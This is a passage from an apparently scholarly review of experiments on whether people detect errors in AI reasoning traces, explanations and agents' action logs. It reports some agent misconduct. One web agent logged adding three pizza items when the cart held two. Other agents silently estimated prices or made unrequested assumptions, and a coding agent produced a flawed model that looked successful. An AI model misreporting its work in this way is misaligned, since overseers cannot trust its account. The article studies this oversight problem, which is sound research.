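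Haag and the two analyses by Vaccaro and colleagues therefore agree that people perform moderately better with AI help than alone. Their findings on explanations seem to differ, but Haag's figure of 0.09 is the better guide to what an explanation adds, because it comes from comparing people with and without explanations in the same studies. Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2026 that people gained more over working alone in experiments where the AI explained itself, but those experiments may also have used different tasks or better AI, and the team treats the comparison as exploratory. Most of the studies behind Haag's figure used older kinds of explanation, so the average may be different for explanations by current language models.

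A small average gain does not show that people have become better at spotting errors. A gain as small as Haag's could come entirely from people agreeing more often with systems that are usually right, as Dana's advantage over Omar could when the system was right nine times in ten. The pooled figures can't rule this out because they combine decisions on right and wrong recommendations.

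## Experiments on visible reasoning

An explanation written after an answer supports that answer, whereas a reasoning trace comes before the answer and may contain false starts, corrections and the step where the model went wrong. Readers might therefore catch more errors with a trace than with an explanation. The experiments testing this are recent, and their participants were mostly students or paid online workers.

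### Errors planted in moral reasoning

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, recruited 800 online workers in the United States. Each participant saw a picture and a short description of one social situation, then read an AI's step-by-step reasoning and its verdict on whether the conduct was morally acceptable. Participants said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error, then rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with the verdict and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgements.

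The researchers first checked the reasoning for errors. They then left some texts correct and planted one error in each of the others: an omission, a contradiction or a hallucination. In an invented example, a woman takes an umbrella from a stand in a café, and the description says that it is hers. An omission removes a step that the verdict depends on, such as the statement that she owns the umbrella. A contradiction makes one step conflict with another, for example by later calling it a stranger's umbrella. A hallucination adds a detail found in neither the picture nor the description, such as a waiter who hands her the umbrella.

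The verdict varied independently of the planted error. Each of the 400 situations came with a label, acceptable or unacceptable, from an existing collection of moral problems. For each situation, the researchers prepared one text with a verdict that matched the label and one with a verdict that contradicted it. The table shows how many participants reported an error, and its last column gives d′, calculated from the overall rates.

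| Reasoning | Error reported, all texts | Verdict matched the label | Verdict contradicted the label | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound (false alarms) | 15.5% | 4% | 27% | – |
| Omission | 39.4% | 31% | 48% | 0.75 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 55% | 82% | 1.51 |
| Hallucination | 66.3% | 51% | 78% | 1.44 |

Participants reported about two-thirds of the contradictions and hallucinations but fewer than two-fifths of the omissions. Omissions are harder to notice than contradictions because the reader has to think of a missing sentence rather than compare two that are there. Similarly, the person whose agent never checked the museum's opening hours has to notice a missing step.

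However, as Park and colleagues acknowledge, participants may not have seen some of these omissions as errors. People often leave obvious premises out of arguments, and a participant who could fill the gap had little reason to report it. The low figure may therefore partly reflect sensible reading.

Participants also used the verdict to judge the reasoning. When the verdict contradicted the label, they reported more errors in every kind of text, including the sound ones. A verdict they disliked also made them worse at telling omissions from sound reasoning, with d′ falling from about 1.25 when the verdict matched the label to 0.56 when it didn't. It may be slightly unfair to call all of their mistaken reports false alarms, because a reader who rejects a moral verdict has some reason to suspect a bad premise, even if the researchers found none.

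The verdict affected trust more than the quality of the reasoning did. Sound texts received an average trust rating of 4.45 when the verdict matched the label and 1.97 when it didn't. Texts with a hallucination received 3.02 when the verdict matched. Among people who read flawed texts, those who reported no error trusted the system about as much as people who read sound texts (3.12 versus 3.23), while those who reported an error gave it an average of 1.99.

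Omissions were also the errors that people most often missed while still agreeing with the verdict or trusting the system. How often this happened is unclear. The paper's main text gives 27.5 per cent of omission texts, but an appendix gives 42 per cent for matching verdicts and 35 per cent for the others, apparently by the same definition.

People probably notice fewer errors than this in ordinary use, when no question about errors prompts them to look for one. Participants also answered only yes or no, so those who said yes might have had something other than the planted error in mind.

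Park and colleagues gave the same task to AI models, which also did worst on omissions. Their results depended heavily on how the request was worded. With the general question that human participants answered, an AI judge reported 31 per cent of omissions and raised false alarms on 20 per cent of the sound texts. With definitions of the three kinds of error, it reported 79 per cent of omissions, and its false alarm rate didn't change. When the instructions also told it to look for a missing premise, it reported 90 per cent of omissions but raised false alarms on half of the sound texts. Its d′ was 0.35 with the general question, 1.65 with the definitions and 1.28 with the added instruction. That instruction therefore mainly made the judge more likely to report an error, whether or not the text contained one.

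The results may overstate how well the definitions work, because the researchers had selected the texts using a similar automatic check. They did not give the definitions to human readers, which would be an easy way to test whether a short checklist helps.

### Confident wording

The researchers also varied how certain the reasoning sounded by changing a few words at random. Hedged texts used words such as "might" and "seems", while confident ones used "definitely" or "it is evident that". Participants reported errors in 50.4 per cent of hedged texts, 47.0 per cent of neutral ones and 40.5 per cent of confident ones. The drop for confident wording was statistically significant. Average trust hardly changed (2.56, 2.70 and 2.70 respectively), so the effect would not have shown up in a trust questionnaire.

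Park and colleagues conclude that a confident tone suppresses scrutiny. But their percentages seem to include the sound texts, since participants reported errors in about 58 per cent of the flawed texts alone. Confident wording may therefore have made people less willing to report any error, real or imagined (a change in response bias). The drop was largest for omissions, which may mean people also became less sensitive to them, but the researchers didn't test sensitivity separately.

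Agreement with the verdict didn't depend on tone either. This seems to conflict with an experiment by Sun and colleagues, cited in *Human-AI Chain-of-Thought* (Conklin and North, 2026), in which the certainty of the wording changed how much people relied on the AI. The tasks may explain the difference. Sun and colleagues asked people to verify facts, and people with no view of their own on a fact may give more weight to how sure the AI sounds than they would on a moral question.

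### One solution in six formats

Lim and colleagues knew which step of each flawed text contained the mistake, and they asked participants to point to it. This shows whether readers have found the actual error, which a yes-or-no question can't do. The 50 participants were students on courses that one of the researchers taught. The problems were school arithmetic, logic puzzles and factual questions that required combining several facts.

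Each student judged one problem in all six formats, in random order, and some versions contained an error. In the table, "located" counts only the flawed texts in which the student pointed to a particular step. The last column shows how many students chose each format as most helpful overall, and five students saw no difference.

| Format | Flawed texts noticed | False alarms | Error located | Chosen as most helpful |
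|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare answer | 25 of 26 | 3 of 24 | 15 of 25 | 3 |
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 22 of 24 | 2 of 26 | 21 of 22 | 11 |
| Several attempts and a majority vote | 43 of 46 | 13 of 104 | 30 of 41 | 0 |
| Plan, then solve | 23 of 24 | 5 of 26 | 12 of 21 | 13 |
| Smaller problems solved in order | 24 of 26 | 5 of 24 | 19 of 21 | 11 |
| General template applied to the problem | 26 of 27 | 4 of 23 | 12 of 23 | 7 |

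Lim and colleagues emphasize the contrast between plain reasoning and the plan format. With plain reasoning, students raised false alarms on 7.7 per cent of correct texts and located 95.5 per cent of the errors. With the plan format, which more students preferred, they raised false alarms on 19.2 per cent of correct texts and located 57.1 per cent of the errors.

The two formats differ by only three false alarms. If they were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about two times in five. Students were also not much worse at noticing that a solution contained an error when it was in the plan format, with a d′ of about 2.6 compared with 2.8 for plain reasoning.

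The difference in locating errors is stronger evidence. A gap that large would arise by chance less than once in 100 experiments, although this calculation treats the judgements as independent when the same students judged both formats. None of the 12 students who found the faulty step in a planned solution chose the correct type of error, compared with 10 of the 21 who found it in plain reasoning.

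A plan may make errors harder to locate because the same mistake can appear both in the plan and when the model carries it out. A student who pointed to the later step would have noticed the problem but received no credit for locating it. The formats also differed in length and wording, so structure may not be the only cause.

Lim and colleagues conclude that students' preferences diverged from their performance. This is true of the plan format, but students preferred it to plain reasoning by only two votes. They judged the formats more accurately when asked narrower questions. They most often chose plain reasoning as the easiest format for detecting errors, and it had the fewest false alarms. They most often chose the format that used smaller problems for finding where the reasoning went wrong, and they located 19 of 21 errors in it.

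The students noticed more than 90 per cent of flawed texts in every format, even when they saw little more than an answer. The design probably helped them, because a student who has just read three versions that reach 18 will be suspicious of a fourth that reaches 20. Few users see the same problem solved six times, so the experiment is better evidence of how formats compare than of how many errors people would catch.

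### Real mistakes on hard questions

In both experiments, the errors were small edits to otherwise sound reasoning. Palod and colleagues instead used mistakes that DeepSeek R1 had made on questions from the engineering entrance exam. They randomly assigned participants to five groups of 25, and each participant judged eight answers, half of them wrong. Participants earned 25 cents for each correct judgement, so they had a reason to read carefully.

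One group saw only the answers. Each of the other groups also saw the reasoning trace, a summary of it, an argument for the answer, or arguments for and against the answer. The rates for wrong answers below follow from the paper's accuracy figures, and d′ follows from the two acceptance rates.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
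| Nothing | 60.9% | 53% | 53.8% | 0.19 |
| Summary of the trace | 64.6% | 52% | 56.2% | 0.32 |
| Argument for the answer | 75.0% | 58% | 58.3% | 0.46 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 47% | 60.4% | 0.54 |
| Reasoning trace | 76.0% | 55% | 60.4% | 0.58 |

In the table, people who read the reasoning traces accepted 15 points more of the right answers than people who saw only the answers, but only about two points more of the wrong ones. This doesn't support Palod and colleagues' description of the traces as "persuasive but not informative", meaning that they make people accept more answers whether or not the answers are right. Purely persuasive text would have raised both rates by similar amounts.

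Palod and colleagues also state that traces increased false trust, the share of accepted answers that were wrong, but their figures show that it fell from 47.3 per cent with answers alone to 41.9 per cent with traces. They attribute the high figure for answers alone to participants' limited knowledge, but they had selected participants in all five groups for this trait.

It is also unclear whether traces made people better judges, since the data are compatible with a moderate benefit or none. The rise in d′ from 0.19 to 0.58 is about 1.5 times its standard error, so chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about once in seven experiments. The true uncertainty is probably greater, because each participant made eight judgements, and a few careful or careless people could shift a group's average. Palod and colleagues report these comparisons without significance tests.

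The one-sided argument better fits the description "persuasive", since it raised acceptance of right answers by 14 points and of wrong answers by 5. Its readers were still slightly more accurate than people who saw only the answers.

The result for summaries matters most for commercial products, which usually hide the raw trace. People who read a summary judged 56.2 per cent of answers correctly, only slightly more than people who saw no reasoning. The summaries were written by GPT-4o-mini, a small, older model, and were limited to 250 words. A longer summary from a better model might keep more of what a reader needs. The groups were also small enough that the gap between summaries and full traces could be due to chance.

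After each judgement, participants said whether the display had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes for 83 per cent of the one-sided arguments and 56.5 per cent of the traces. Yet the arguments came from a model that had taken no part in producing the answers.

The counts behind these ratings can be worked out from the paper's percentages. When people found a trace helpful, they accepted 55 of 62 right answers and 43 of 51 wrong ones, so they could hardly tell them apart. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 20 of 38 right answers but only 11 of 49 wrong ones. This gives a d′ of 0.20 for the helpful traces and 0.82 for the unhelpful ones. A feeling of understanding was therefore a poor sign that someone had judged the answer well. But finding a trace helpful may not have caused the poor judgements. People gave the rating last, so they may have called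 a trace helpful because they had already accepted its answer.

In Palod and colleagues' experiment, people who said they knew the answer immediately were right 80.0 per cent of the time if they saw only the AI's answer and 63.6 per cent if they read a trace. Among people who said they couldn't solve the problem, the figures were 46.7 and 58.9 per cent. The researchers write that traces and summaries helped most when participants were familiar with a problem, but these figures don't support that for traces. A trace may distract people who could have checked the answer themselves and give the others some basis for judging it. Few people claimed to know an answer immediately, though, so this pattern needs testing in a larger experiment.

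### Arguments for and against

Palod and colleagues recommend showing two-sided arguments. Compared with showing only the answers, this was the only display that clearly raised acceptance of right answers (by seven percentage points) and lowered acceptance of wrong ones (by six). But the claim that only this display improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones can't be correct, because people who read the traces did at least as well.

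Adding the case against an answer mostly made readers more cautious. Their acceptance rate was seven percentage points lower for right answers and 11 points lower for wrong ones than that of readers who saw the one-sided argument. Their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, measured by d′, was only slightly better, at 0.54 compared with 0.46.

This caution may arise because the researchers told DeepSeek V3 to argue against every answer, including the right ones. In the paper's example, the AI has solved an integral correctly, and the argument against its answer lists mistakes that somebody might make, such as forgetting a factor of a half. A reader who can't do the integral can't tell that the AI made none of these mistakes. Such objections lower confidence in every answer, which is useful when accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one.

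A model that objected only when it had found a specific fault might improve sensitivity more. An objection would then be evidence that the answer was wrong, provided the model was good at finding faults.

### Visual layouts

Raw traces can run to thousands of words, and much of this may be repetition. In one trace used in *RETRACE* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025), DeepSeek R1 worked out how many years passed between 1410 and 1422. Steps that checked or refined the answer made up 88 per cent of the trace.

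The ReTrace system uses another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to divide a reasoning trace into phases, such as defining the problem, finding a first solution and checking it, and to summarise each phase. One layout shows the phases as large blocks that open to show smaller steps and then the original text. The other arranges them along a timeline, with longer phases taking up more space. Eighteen people used both layouts and the raw text, with a different problem for each format.

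People found the layouts easier to use than the raw text, with median ratings on a seven-point scale of 6 for the timeline, 5 for the blocks and 4 for the raw text. All but one person preferred one of the layouts to the raw text. People also described the model's strategy better with the layouts, scoring a median of 1.5 out of 2 with each layout and 1 with the raw text, but they were no faster.

These results don't show how much better people understood the reasoning itself. Both layouts displayed summaries of each phase, which participants could use when writing their own. The layouts also displayed the share of the trace devoted to checking, which probably explains why people estimated this share almost exactly with the layouts but missed it by about 15 percentage points with the raw text.

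Participants had to find the step at which the model became confident in its answer, which the layouts did not display directly. Of 18 participants, 13 succeeded with the blocks, 11 with the raw text and eight with the timeline. An easier display did not reliably help people find a particular point in the reasoning.

The layouts also didn't help people judge whether the answer was right. Seventeen of the 18 judged it correctly with the raw text, 17 with the blocks and 16 with the timeline. The problems were so easy that there was almost no room for improvement. One was to work out how many hair clips a girl sold in total if she sold 48 in April and half as many in May. Felder and colleagues' results therefore don't show whether a good layout helps people catch errors on harder problems.

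Conklin and North report that Fernandes and colleagues tested displays that users rated more highly but that did not improve users' performance. Conklin and North also cite a study in which highlighting parts of the reasoning helped people recognize correct answers but could make incorrect ones more persuasive.

### Which steps the answer depended on

To understand how a model reached its answer, readers have to know which steps mattered. Lim and colleagues cite a finding by Bogdan and colleagues that a few steps in a trace disproportionately influence the final answer. If readers could identify those steps, they would know where to check first.

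Lim and colleagues asked students which step led most directly to the answer, and measured how much they agreed using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance agreement. Alpha was 0.37 for the majority vote, 0.30 for plain reasoning, 0.26 for the plan format and 0.11 for the template format. Students were more likely to notice a change of approach in the plan and template formats, but this did not lead them to agree on which step mattered.

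If each solution had a single most important step, the low agreement among the students means that many of them were wrong about it. Even if they had agreed, they could still have been wrong, because the text may leave out what produced the answer, as it often did in the tests with planted hints.

To test whether people who read a trace learn what the answer depended on, researchers could delete or alter one step at a time, let the model continue from there, and record how often its answer changed. They could then ask readers to predict which changes would make a difference, and compare the predictions with the results. None of the experiments in this section did this, so they don't show whether readers learn what the answer depended on.

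Conklin and North plan to ask users to trace dependencies in a prototype that draws a model's written reasoning as a graph. They warn that a link in the graph is an interpretation of the text and doesn't establish a causal path inside the model. They intend to check the graph against the judgements of human annotators, which would test how well it represents the text but not whether the text reflects what happens inside the model.

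### Easy and hard problems, planted and real errors

People's success in these experiments varied more with the task than with the display. Students in Lim and colleagues' study noticed over 90 per cent of flawed texts, and participants in Felder and colleagues' study made 50 correct judgements out of 54. In Palod and colleagues' study, participants were right at most 60 per cent of the time with any display, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Readers in Park and colleagues' study had success rates between these.

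Fok and Weld's account of verifiability offers a reason. Someone who can do school arithmetic can check every line of an arithmetic solution, whatever its format. Given an integral they can't solve, they can follow the wording of a solution without knowing whether each step is valid. A trace should therefore help most with problems that people can't easily solve but whose steps they can check. None of these experiments was designed to use such problems, so the results may underestimate how much traces can help.

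Planted errors also differ from real ones in ways that could make them harder or easier to find. A planted error leaves the surrounding text fluent and confident, and in Park and colleagues' experiment it was unrelated to whether the verdict was right. When a model has difficulty with a problem, its reasoning may show hesitation, restarts or two different results, which readers can take as warnings. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, 56 per cent of the traces that readers found unhelpful led to wrong answers, compared with 45 per cent of those they found helpful. If readers were reacting to signs of difficulty, those signs only weakly indicated a wrong answer.

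Hesitation can also mislead users, because reasoning models often recheck answers that are already right. Some participants in Felder and colleagues' study became more doubtful when they saw repeated checks, but most said that understanding the process made them more confident.

An error planted for an experiment has a definite place in the text and contrasts with the sound steps around it. A real mistake may instead start with a misreading of the question, after which every step follows correctly. Readers who check only whether each step follows from the one before would miss the mistake.

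Conklin and North plan to compare ordinary chat, chat with raw reasoning and their own workspace, using conversations that contain both correct and incorrect advice. They intend to report separately how often people accept wrong advice and how often they reject right advice, so readers could calculate d′ for each display.

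## Experiments and workplace studies with agents' action logs

An agent's log records dozens of events, whereas a model's answer to one question gives the reader a single argument to follow. Users also often come back to the log after doing something else. In the first of three studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, participants found the log of Magentic-UI, the web-browsing agent, wordy and repetitive. One said it was hard to go back after missing a point.

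Besides their length, logs are hard to use because an early mistake can spoil later steps, so the entry that shows a failure may not be where things went wrong. *From Watching to Steering* (Yan, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that had to compare two designs and write up the result as a web page. Its log marked three errors in the same red, although the first, a refused web search, did no harm because later searches worked. The other two happened because the agent lacked the tool for writing files. It tried to squeeze its notes into one long command, which the computer rejected, and then called the missing tool anyway.

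An action log does not show information that the agent never looked at. When participants in the first study asked for all the tuna appetizers on a recipe site, the agent often failed to scroll down to the appetizer recipes, although their heading was on the screen. A log of the pages it opened would not show that it had missed them.

The user's goal can also change during the run. Some participants added dishes to an order after seeing the menu. Another noticed that the agent had found only five of six recipes and decided this was "probably good enough". So whether a run contains an error can depend on what the user wants by the time they read the log.

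### An aquarium price and a pizza order

The 12 participants in that study worked for a large technology firm and knew about agents. They ran three tasks at once, and the researchers checked the results by hand.

| Task | Completed attempts | Wrong results |
|---|---|---|
| Add a Hawaiian pizza to an online cart | 9 | 1 |
| List a recipe site's tuna appetizers | 10 | 5 |
| Work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes | 12 | 10 |

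The agent's most common mistake in the aquarium task was to estimate the youth price when it couldn't find one, which happened six times. Three of the users noticed, but none of the three got the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington state, which affects the price. Only two people noticed, one because the agent asked about it and the other because they happened to be watching. The researchers accepted such default choices as correct unless the participant had asked for something else, so a stricter count might have found more than ten failures.

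In the one failed pizza order, the user read in the log that the agent had added three items to the cart and believed it, but the cart held only two. To catch the error, the user needed to check the cart rather than read the log more carefully. Yan and colleagues heard a related complaint from 12 experienced users of coding agents, who said that existing logs often describe actions without evidence that a reader can verify.

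The researchers chose tasks that sometimes made the agent fail, and every participant had the log. The study therefore shows that people can miss important errors even with a detailed log, but not how often agents fail in ordinary use or whether the log helped. Some participants also saw a warning sign and carried on. One said "I'm just gonna trust it" after noticing that the agent wasn't on the aquarium's official website.

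### A faster check and more false confidence

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues next tried three ways of summarizing a finished run, again with 12 people. A flowchart showed the agent's steps, a short text linked its statements to screenshots, and a checklist set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People correctly judged 39 per cent of the wrong outputs with the flowchart, 52 per cent with the text and 65 per cent with the checklist. When they accepted a wrong output, they often explained that the process had looked reasonable. However, each summary was tested on a different set of tasks, so the errors in the checklist's tasks may have been easier to catch.

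For the third study, the researchers added the checklist to the full log and linked each item to the relevant passage and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged four outputs with this display and four with the original log. Half the outputs were wrong. The counts below were calculated from the paper's percentages and average ratings.

| | Original log | Redesigned display |
|---|---|---|
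| Wrong outputs recognized | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right outputs accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Accuracy | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time when people found the error | 271 s | 230 s |
| Average confidence when they missed it (1–7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

People found exactly as many errors with either display. The small gain in accuracy (g = 0.18) came from two fewer false alarms.

Hedges' g divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread. People who found an error took 41 seconds less with the new display, and times typically varied by about 62 seconds, so g is 41 ÷ 62, or about 0.67. Correcting for small samples lowers this to 0.65, which the paper reports as −0.65 because the time fell. The same calculation gives a g of 0.85 for confidence in missed errors.

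With 12 people, all of these figures are very uncertain. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the time saved runs from −1.54 to 0.12, so the new display might save a lot of time or slow people down slightly. The interval for accuracy runs from −0.52 to 0.94, and the interval for confidence runs from 0.01 to 1.88, which only just excludes zero. The intervals for time and confidence may be too narrow, because the calculation treats several judgements by the same person as if they came from different people. The time comparison also covers only the errors that people found, which may have differed between the displays.

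The tie at 13 out of 24 also doesn't prove that the redesign made no difference to finding errors. By a rough calculation, the true difference could be up to 28 percentage points in either direction. A study this small can reveal a problem worth investigating, such as greater confidence in wrong results, but it can't rule out a useful improvement.

The extra confidence may have come from the display's green ticks, which looked like independent checks. But the researchers wrote the checklist from the agent's own account, so if the agent wrongly logged that it had met a requirement, the display still showed a tick. The study may have understated the display's benefits, because participants could use a browser and many did the task themselves, an effort several said they wouldn't make in everyday life.

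### Finding a step in the log

A better layout can help people who already know what they are looking for. Yan and colleagues gave 20 people with experience of coding agents ten multiple-choice questions about excerpts from real logs. Each person saw five excerpts as plain text and five in VibeTrace, which shows the agent's actions as a branching tree. They answered 95 per cent of the questions correctly with the tree and 76 per cent with the text, and took an average of 44 seconds instead of 100. Differences this large would rarely arise by chance.

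This is much clearer evidence of a benefit than the checklist study provides, but the tasks differed. Here, participants answered multiple-choice questions about what the agent had done, where it had failed or why, so they knew what to look for. The person with the wrong aquarium price had no such question to guide them. A tree may make it easy to trace a failed command to its cause without helping anyone suspect that a price is an estimate.

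### Choices that nobody asked for

An agent that assumes a family lives out of state is filling a gap in its instructions, not necessarily breaking them. Its log shows what it did but not the alternatives. Two studies from late 2026 tested displays that draw attention to such choices.

In *Agentic Path Maps*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues (2026) at the University of Washington showed 48 novice analysts the results of data analyses on whether having children affects how often people have extramarital affairs, and whether the size of a group of capuchin monkeys affects its chances of winning a fight. The answer to each question depends on choices such as which other factors the analysis takes into account. Expert analysts had judged all the versions of the analyses defensible, but some gave positive results and others negative ones.

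Each participant answered one question after seeing a single analysis, always the one with the highest or lowest result. For the other question, they saw three or nine analyses side by side, with the choices behind each. They stated what they believed before and after, which let the researchers calculate how far each person had moved towards the extreme result:

weight of advice = (final belief − initial belief) ÷ (result shown − initial belief).

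Someone who starts at 0, sees a result of 10 and ends at 6 gives the advice a weight of 0.6. Seeing the alternatives lowered the average weight by 0.28 (a standardized effect of −0.63), so this person might have ended at about 3 instead. Participants also ended closer to the middle of the full set of results.

People spent about 138 seconds longer on the display with alternatives and rated the task as more complex and the presentation as harder to follow. Seeing nine analyses instead of three seemed to add little benefit, although the comparison was too small to be sure. If people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain, few would spend two extra minutes on a pair of museum tickets, but many might before publishing a result.

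Participants rarely thought of the alternatives themselves. When the researchers asked what they would try next, only six of the 48 named a specific change to the analysis, and ten more mentioned changing the method or the factors in general terms. If a log doesn't show what else the agent could have done, users have to imagine it, which most of these participants didn't do.

The experiment measured how far people deferred to a valid but unrepresentative result, so it doesn't show that they would catch more mistakes. The single analysis was also deliberately a worst case. If an agent had happened to choose a typical analysis, it would have misled people less, and seeing the alternatives would have made less difference.

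In *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto tested a different display, a chat panel called Sidecar that sits next to the agent's window. While the agent works, Sidecar lists decisions the agent has made without instructions and suggests other directions to explore. Sixteen employees of a large technology company used agents to make short videos or build simple web applications, once with Sidecar and once without. The table gives the participants' median ratings on a seven-point scale.

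| What participants rated | Without Sidecar | With Sidecar | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Considering alternatives that would not have occurred to them | 4.0 | 6.0 | .021 |
| Understanding the agent's activity during the wait | 4.5 | 5.0 | .268 |
| Noticing the agent's unrequested choices | 5.0 | 6.0 | .242 |
| Mental demand | 2.5 | 5.0 | .003 |

Participants reported considering more alternatives but finding the work more demanding. Their ratings for understanding and for noticing unrequested choices also rose, but with 16 people those increases could easily be due to chance. All four measures are self-reported, so they capture perceived understanding at best. Pu and colleagues did not measure how much people deferred to the agent.

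The interviews were more favourable. Six people described discovering an unwanted decision while the agent was still working, and one said that without Sidecar they had understood what the agent was building only when they saw the finished interface. But the listed decisions also have to be relevant to the user. A designer with no coding background wanted to know where the agent had got the font and spacing, but she received suggestions about an algorithm, which she had deliberately left to the agent.

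### Watching and drifting away

Users can notice a bad decision during a run only if they are watching, and even those who intend to supervise an agent are often doing something else. Before building Sidecar, Pu and colleagues interviewed 12 people who used agents daily. Ten said they often watched the agent to catch errors or wrong assumptions, and one had stopped a run after seeing it search the wrong folder. But 11 also said they switched to other work while they waited, and seven turned to their phones or social media. These habits overlap, so the figures don't show that people began by watching a run and then lost interest in it.

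Waiting times help explain this. In the trial, the typical wait lasted a little over a minute, but participants couldn't predict when the agent would finish or need them. They spent 35 per cent of the waiting time in other browser tabs without Sidecar and 13 per cent with it. People who kept watching had trouble too. In the earlier interviews, one person said they regularly missed the end of a run even while watching for it, and another couldn't follow the agent's activity and said, "I basically trust it."

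Sidecar brought people back to the agent's tab, but they did not necessarily read the agent's log. Many said they paid more attention to Sidecar than to the code in the main window. If a summary panel omits a decision, users who rely on the panel may be less likely to find that decision in the full log.

A visible failure might also restore attention. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in some tasks, visibly failed a test in others, and in others contained a "silent" defect that the supplied tests didn't catch. People fixed the silent defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came immediately after a visible failure, but in only one of 11 when one task with correct code came in between.

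The evidence that a visible failure makes people vigilant for just one task is thin. Only six people contributed to the group of 11, and some defects were much harder to find than others. Overall, people fixed about two in five silent defects both before and after they had seen a visible failure. The 50 per cent success rate immediately after a visible failure is therefore only modestly higher than usual, and most of the contrast comes from the unusually low rate in the group of 11.

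### From looking to fixing

The programming experiment also shows that supervision can fail even when people are paying attention. Participants could read the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent, and they knew that the supplied tests covered only basic functions. They still fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

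| Stage reached | Cases, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked something relevant to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could expose the defect | 35 |
| Recognized the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

People fixed the other two defects by less targeted checks, which brings the total to 28.

The largest drop was between cases where people checked something and cases where they checked something relevant. In one task, the agent had to add up a customer's charges, and its code ignored refunds. Neither rerunning the supplied example nor testing a cancelled charge would necessarily reveal this. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. In five cases, people produced evidence that exposed a defect but didn't understand what it meant.

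More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent defects. Self-described beginners fixed 17 per cent, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced programmers 57 per cent, though the beginner and advanced groups had only six and seven members. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. If this result holds in larger samples, subject knowledge matters more than familiarity with the tool.

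Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, studied expertise in more realistic work. Twenty professionals at a large technology company had 30 minutes to do a task from a real hiring assessment, and all used the same coding agent. They had to build a model that predicts which employees will leave, using data that didn't record who had left. The instructions mentioned this gap.

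Left to itself, the agent filled the gap by inventing a label for "likely to leave" from facts such as working patterns. It then used the same facts to predict the label, which made the result meaningless. For example, if everyone with fewer than five meetings a week were labelled a leaver, the number of meetings would predict the label almost perfectly but give no information about who really leaves.

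Fifteen participants produced a notebook (a document combining code and results) that contained a trained model. Eleven of these models had the flaw, and none of the 11 participants who produced them noticed it, although four had high expertise in data science. The agent's work looked finished, and its suspiciously high accuracy score looked like success.

Experts understood their own results better than novices did, averaging 51 per cent on the researchers' measure of understanding, compared with 22 per cent. But three of the eight experts scored zero. One of them handed the work to three further agents, chose not to examine their intermediate steps, and ran out of time to review what they produced. Expertise seems to help mainly when people use it to examine the work.

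Examining an agent's work has a drawback, as it did in the studies of alternatives. The seven participants with the best understanding completed an average of 30 per cent of the required output, while the other 11 whom the researchers could score completed 76 per cent. One designer with little data science experience pasted in the instructions, later asked the agent whether its work met the requirements, and finished everything but scored zero for understanding. Reading alone was not enough for another designer, who kept reading but admitted that they could not "really pick out issues".

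People who said beforehand that they trusted AI and were comfortable delegating to it were more confident in their output, but their notebooks were no better.

Ma and colleagues gave everyone the same tool with the same display, so the study can't show whether the agent's record of its work helped or harmed anyone. With so few participants, the comparisons between experts and novices are only suggestive. The study does show that even skilled people with access to the code and the agent's messages can miss a serious flaw.

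### Counting approvals and interruptions

Laboratory studies are small and artificial, and workplace studies can draw on unrepresentative participants. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who used agents professionally, 12 of them from the researchers' own company. Confidentiality agreements and competition made developers elsewhere reluctant to take part. Much of the evidence in this field comes from employees of large technology companies, who know far more about agents than most people do.

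Companies that run agents could provide much larger samples by counting how often users approve an action, interrupt a run or let the agent continue without asking for approval. These counts describe real tasks with real consequences, but on their own they can't isolate the effect of the display. If two people each approve 98 actions out of 100, one may have read every entry and the other none. An experienced user might approve everything in advance and interrupt only when something looks wrong, so they would seem careless judging by their approvals and vigilant judging by their interruptions.

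Changes over time are also hard to interpret. Suppose users interrupt an agent twice as often after a company introduces a more detailed log. They may be catching more errors, or the extra detail may be leading them to stop correct actions. The agent may also have become less reliable, or customers may have started giving it harder tasks. To find out, the company would have to assign the old and new logs to users at random and check independently whether the actions they approved or stopped were mistaken.

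The programming experiment gives a reason to distrust counts of activity. In 65 of the 71 cases with a silent defect, people did some extra checking, so a simple count would have made nearly everyone look diligent. Typing speed and cursor speed didn't distinguish those who fixed the defect from those who missed it. But people spent 62 per cent of the time not typing when they succeeded and 43 per cent when they failed. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that people may have been reading or thinking while they weren't typing. A company's usage data could easily record that time as inactivity.

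### What investigators can recover

The flaw that 11 participants missed in the hiring task was in their notebooks, and the two researchers who graded the work found it. The graders had expertise in data science and a list of eight points to assess, one of which was this flaw. An AI model also helped them by proposing a score for each point and citing the relevant parts of the notebook. The graders checked all 160 proposed scores and corrected 15, mostly because the model had missed the flaw.

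The participants had the same notebooks, but they had to build them in half an hour and think of the possible faults themselves. On the relational account, the work was observable to a specialist with a specific question and time to answer it, but not necessarily to the person who has to decide whether to submit it. The comparison can't show which of the graders' advantages mattered most, since the graders had all of them at once.

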